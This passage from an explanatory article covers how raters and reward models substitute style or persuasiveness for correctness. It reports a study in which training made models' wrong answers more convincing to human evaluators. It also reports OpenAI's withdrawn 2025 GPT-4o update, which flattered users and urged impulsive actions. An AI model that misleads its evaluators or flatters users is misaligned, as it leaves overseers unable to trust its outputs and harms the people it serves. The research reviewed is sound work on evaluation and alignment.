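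The researchers trained the reading model with two different reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models. They had too few ratings to train a reward model for programs, so they used a rule that imitated the raters. Raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the rule gave a reward of 1 to programs that passed the two simplest tests in the set and 0 to all others. The rule's correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation between raters (0.63) and higher than that of true correctness with raters' verdicts (0.49).

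Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The outputs came from before and after training and covered 250 questions per task. The evaluators did not know which model had produced each output, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | False approvals before training | False approvals after training |
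|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The false approval rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on programs. The rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the increase. After training, evaluators of the reading questions approved more than half of the wrong answers.

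The raters do not seem to have become careless. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension answers from both models, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one. When the researchers trained models directly on true correctness in a further experiment, the models became more accurate and false approvals rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward was responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

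In 2025, other researchers who had planned to build on the study found serious problems in its code. During training, the reward model never received the passage the question was about, so it could reward an argument only for how plausible it sounded. The language model received only the beginning of the passage. The critics used GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it classified about 86 to 88 percent of the shortened ones as insufficient to settle the question. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

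The critics reran the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced the language model with a newer one, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50. They then reintroduced the missing-text problems but kept the other changes. Accuracy remained near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passages therefore account for most of the gain in accuracy, while the newer model or the changed prompts were enough to stop the fall. The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model.

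The original researchers replied that the flawed reward was part of the design, because it represented raters who have no time to check a long article. They said they had neither instructed the model to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded deception. They added that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, particularly when used by developers with less computing power than the leading companies.

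Their reply is reasonable about intent, but it does not justify the claim that a standard training setup produced the effect. A rater with three minutes can at least search the passage for the relevant lines, but the reward model did not have the passage, and the paper did not disclose this.

Raters still approved more wrong answers from the trained models, so optimizing a reward that cannot measure correctness can make errors harder to catch. The size of the effect on reading questions is a poor guide to training in which the reward model has access to the evidence. The criticism applies less to the programming result, but the reward there came from a rule rather than ratings. Nobody rated the persuasiveness of the outputs separately, so the study cannot show which quality, if any, raters substituted for correctness.

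The corrected run does not show that the danger is gone either, because a model can become more accurate overall while its remaining mistakes become more convincing. Researchers would need a new study with raters to determine whether the model's wrong answers, still 28 percent of the total, had become harder to spot.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered a related problem in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind the product, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

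OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that a GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also thinks user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they sometimes favour more agreeable responses. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

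The explanation fits the theory, but OpenAI described it as an early assessment and gave no figures for how much the ratings contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the effect of user ratings cannot be separated from the effects of those changes.

It is also unclear whether users were substituting one quality for another. Users pressing a thumbs-up button are not asked whether the answer is correct, so those who press it after a pleasant reply may be reporting their reaction accurately. In that case, the mistake is treating the reaction as evidence of quality. ChatGPT users also rate answers to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that this makes reward models more sycophantic than independent rating does, because users may hold the false belief in their prompt and honestly judge an answer that agrees with it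 to be correct.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Such trials use thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they were poorly suited to catching a model that had become too eager to please. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the company's release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. After withdrawing it, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block releases over behavioural concerns even when user trials looked good.

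## How to make ratings depend on the intended quality

When raters judge an easier quality instead of the intended one, a developer can change the task, the rating form, the analysis of the scores, the raters or the reward. The task is the best place to start, because later corrections mostly remove the influence of qualities that someone has thought to measure.

### Make the target easier to judge

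People substitute an easier attribute when the target attribute is hard to assess, so the most direct remedy is to make the target easier to assess. For example, a computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean, so the rater's impression of the proof need not count, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Tests can similarly check code, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong. If outputs keep passing the usual tests but failing new ones, the usual tests have themselves become an easy proxy for correctness.

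Most written answers have no such checker, so developers can offer raters sources, more time or AI assistance. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how much this helps. Each question had two possible answers, and the questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so that few participants would already know the answers. The AI answered about 75 percent of the questions correctly, and participants knew only that it was usually right.

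In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, first alone and then again after a conversation with the AI. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, below the AI's 75 percent. The half who read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation scored 73 percent and the rest scored 69 percent, a difference that chance could explain. When the AI was wrong, however, those who had read both arguments were more accurate. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

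Participants in the second experiment received much more help. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they read a reasoned answer by GPT-4 and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer. Accuracy was 73 percent with the list and 74 percent without it. Ten other people did the research without any AI and also averaged 73 percent, and two of them outscored all 106 freelancers. Sources evidently help, since unaided guesses on such questions were only slightly better than chance, but AI assistance did not measurably improve accuracy.

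The freelancers also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. So did a second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took support for any of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion. That would be attribute substitution, because they would be judging whether some of the answer checked out instead of whether it was right. However, no separate group rated how much of each answer checked out.

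If an AI's answers are correct about 75 percent of the time, a rater who accepts all of them will also be about 75 percent accurate, despite approving every wrong answer. A developer should therefore put known wrong answers into the queue and compare assisted raters with a policy of accepting everything. The assistance has failed if the raters do no better than that policy.

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, published by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model did worse. They suspect that people answered the questions they could and otherwise deferred to the model, a strategy that works less well as models' knowledge comes to exceed that of their raters.

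These assistants are all old now, and a current model would probably write a better list of things to look up, since experts judged only about 40 percent of GPT-4's suggestions likely to help. But a current model could also argue more persuasively for a wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate, because the advisers argued for the wrong answer half the time.

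The order in which raters work may matter more than how much help they get. They could research the question before they see the model's conclusion, or read arguments for two rival answers without knowing which one is the model's. Neither experiment tested this, because everyone who used the AI could learn its answer before giving a final verdict.

### Ask about each quality separately

Raters who are asked only which answer is better must decide for themselves how much correctness counts. In *Style Over Substance*, Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji (2025) collected ratings of deliberately flawed answers. Evaluators rated those with factual errors more favourably than those that were too short or ungrammatical. When evaluators scored accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, AI judges' evaluations improved significantly, but crowd workers' did not. This is probably because a separate accuracy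 score draws crowd workers' attention to accuracy but doesn't give them the knowledge or time to judge it. An AI judge may already have the knowledge and need only a prompt to use it.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found a similar pattern in two datasets judged by GPT-4. In one, GPT-4 gave a single overall verdict, and 43 percent of preferred answers contained bold text, compared with 17 percent of rejected ones. In the other, GPT-4 scored truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following separately, and the researchers averaged the scores. The shares there were 3.2 and 2.6 percent. The datasets contain different answers, so the rating method may not explain the whole difference.

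Separate scales don't remove every bias either. Zhang and colleagues also tested a reward model that combines scores for several qualities. It showed no bias for or against lists, but it scored the version with bold text higher 98 percent of the time.

Having human raters score each quality on a separate scale costs little and is worth doing, mainly because it lets a developer check whether accuracy scores merely follow a general impression. If they do, the developer can have a different group rate each quality, as Hosking and colleagues did, though this multiplies the cost.

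### Adjust the scores for style

Developers can also leave the votes alone and estimate how much style contributed to them. The operators of Chatbot Arena took this approach in 2024 and described it in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*. The site ranks models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to users' votes, and the adjustment adds terms for style:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

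Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models. Each z compares their answers on one feature (length, headers, bold text or lists), and each coefficient γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The regression estimates the strengths and coefficients together.

The comparisons are proportional. For length, z is based on the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. A 20-token gap (tokens are words or pieces of words) therefore counts much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, where the ratio is 0.33, than between answers of 500 and 520, where it is 0.02.

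Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the features are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other answer would win about 56 percent of votes between equally strong models. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with more lists tend to be longer.

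Even these modest effects changed the ranking considerably, because many models had similar scores:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Arena later extended the method to include the number of emojis and the tone of each conversation, which a language model labeled from very negative to very positive. With this change, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers won 64 percent of their comparisons with neutral ones.

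The adjustment can remove credit for qualities that users have good reason to value. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better, so the regression may attribute some of the improvement to length. Adjusting for tone could cause the same problem. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time, which Arena attributes to requests such as "Roast me". A model that insults the user on request has followed instructions, and the adjustment could remove some of its credit for doing so.

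If the target is usefulness, headings that help a reader find the right paragraph are part of a good answer. The style-adjusted ranking estimates how users would vote if all models wrote in a similar style. It doesn't estimate which model users would rather use or which is most often correct. If a confident wrong answer wins because of a feature the regression doesn't control for, the model still gets credit for the win.

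Both analyses are observational, but a developer can test the adjustment experimentally by showing users the same answers in plain and formatted versions, chosen at random, and treating the versions as two models. Their adjusted strengths should be equal. Where gold labels exist, the adjusted ranking should also match them better than the original does. If it doesn't, the adjustment has removed style without bringing the scores closer to correctness.

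### Replace human raters with AI judges

AI judges are cheap and fast, and they may supply facts that human raters would have to look up. But they also substitute easier criteria for the intended quality. Zhang and colleagues tested this by taking answers with a particular feature and removing only that feature, with 200 pairs for each feature. An unbiased judge should choose each version about half the time. Counting ties as half, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text in 89.5 percent of cases, links in 87 percent, emojis in 87 percent and lists in 76 percent.

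Human raters share some of these preferences. In votes from Chatbot Arena, preferred answers more often contained bold text and lists, though the differences were smaller than in GPT-4's verdicts. Zhang and colleagues found no comparable human preference for emojis or links. Replacing raters with such a judge would therefore swap one set of biases for another that is partly different and sometimes stronger. GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, but *Judging the Judges* found a strong preference for formatting in most of the judges it tested in 2026.

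Newer models are not necessarily better judges of difficult work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals in 92 pairs. The best model matched experts' labels 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for humans. In a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. With 92 pairs, the margin of error around 60 percent is about 10 points, so even the best result is weak evidence of skill. The human estimate also shows that expert raters would still often disagree.

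An AI judge's task is much easier when it is given the right answer. It then only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, which a small model can often do. Developers can therefore use AI judges widely for questions with known answers, but should demand evidence of accuracy before using them elsewhere. A judge may be unreliable if its verdicts change with the formatting, or if its agreement with gold labels falls towards chance on difficult items.

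### Correct the reward

The last chance to correct the problem before training is to make the reward model ignore the quality that is easy to judge. The simplest method is to delete the biased examples, but this can waste data. When Zhang and colleagues removed every pair in which an answer contained bold text or a list, they lost 57 percent of their data, and their reward model became less accurate.

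A more successful method uses a reward model that produces two scores, one for quality and one for format. The two scores together must predict the preferences, while an extra training term pushes the correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting towards zero. The developer can then use the quality score alone. The preference for bold text fell from 89 to 50.5 percent and the preference for lists from 92.5 to 53 percent, with little or no loss of accuracy on a standard test. The method at first reduced accuracy because bold text was so rare. Grouping the examples that contained bold text and skipping the extra term for the rest solved this.

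Counterfactual data augmentation adds training pairs that differ in one chosen respect. A developer might label two versions of an answer as a tie if they differ only in formatting, and mark the correct version as better if they differ only in correctness. A few such pairs can have a large effect. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately added pairs favouring bold text, equal to 0.7 percent of the original data, the reward model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5 to 88 percent. Carelessly written pairs could therefore introduce a new bias just as easily.

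*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews CROME, a method that uses a language model to identify the qualities that should matter. A model trained with CROME won 59.9 percent of length-adjusted comparisons on a public benchmark, up from 52.4 percent with an ordinary reward model. The result comes from a single starting model, with no margin of error given.

#### When a correction moves the problem

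Lamparth and colleagues warn that removing one bias from a reward can shift optimization pressure to another bias, which they call reward bias substitution. This differs from attribute substitution because it concerns what training exploits rather than what a person judges.

They demonstrated it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model. During reinforcement learning, they subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They trained four models at each setting for 600 steps, then tested them on 1,000 multiple-choice questions and 1,000 open trivia questions. For each trivia question, the model also stated the probability that its answer was right.

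| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, computed over groups of answers with similar confidence. The penalty shortened answers as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy showed no decline. But on open questions, the models became less accurate and slightly more confident. Their confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them.

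The gap between confidence and accuracy grew mostly because accuracy fell by 15 points, while confidence rose by only 4. The 95 percent confidence interval for accuracy under the strongest penalty is wide, from 29 to 52 percent. Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty discouraged hedging, which reward models already tend to score low, but they did not test this directly. They also used only one starting model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Sycophancy, measured by how often a model changed its answer when challenged, did not change significantly.

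#### Why a fixed test set cannot reveal the shift

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. The correction appears to have worked if the scores no longer correlate with length but still predict which answers are better. But training produces new answers, and which of them become more likely depends on the starting model as well as the reward.

Suppose a length penalty shortens answers by one standard deviation, and that length and assertiveness are normally distributed in the starting model's answers. If they correlate at −0.3, so that shorter answers tend to be more assertive, the penalty alone raises average assertiveness by 0.3 standard deviations. If the correlation is zero, average assertiveness stays the same, and if the correlation is +0.3, average assertiveness falls. The reward and the test set are identical in all three cases, so the developer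 can't determine which case applies from any score computed from them.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general result. They construct four starting models that share the same reward, correction and test set. After training, two of the models change in a second bias, and only one of those two improves. The other two have no such change, but one improves and the other gets worse. Every possible score on the test set is the same in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in it. Adding more test answers of the same kind would therefore not help distinguish the four cases.

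They also found the gap in practice when they retested a published correction for length on five reward models. Across all answers to a set of prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But a developer who picks the best of several answers compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. On a set of mathematics problems, using one corrected reward model to select answers lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Another published correction improved results for four of the five reward models, though three of its developers also worked on the retest.

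Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published remedies. Five lowered true quality in at least one setting, two of them in the researchers' own retests. Twelve improved quality after training or selection, but nobody had reported enough about other qualities that might have changed. The remaining 13 had no suitable measurement of quality. None of the 30 had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. Many may still work, but a developer cannot tell from the published results. The agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived would need the same scrutiny.

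The researchers advise developers to test the corrected reward in a short training run, or by using it to select the best of several answers, and then examine the outputs. They recommend testing at least two starting models from different sources, because the same correction can help one and harm another. Developers should measure correctness with a judge that does not share the reward model's criteria, and also track at least length, confidence and sycophancy. If quality falls, they can try a weaker correction. An improvement would suggest that the original correction was too strong, while harm at every strength would suggest that it removed something useful. A test that finds no harm applies only to the qualities the developer measured.
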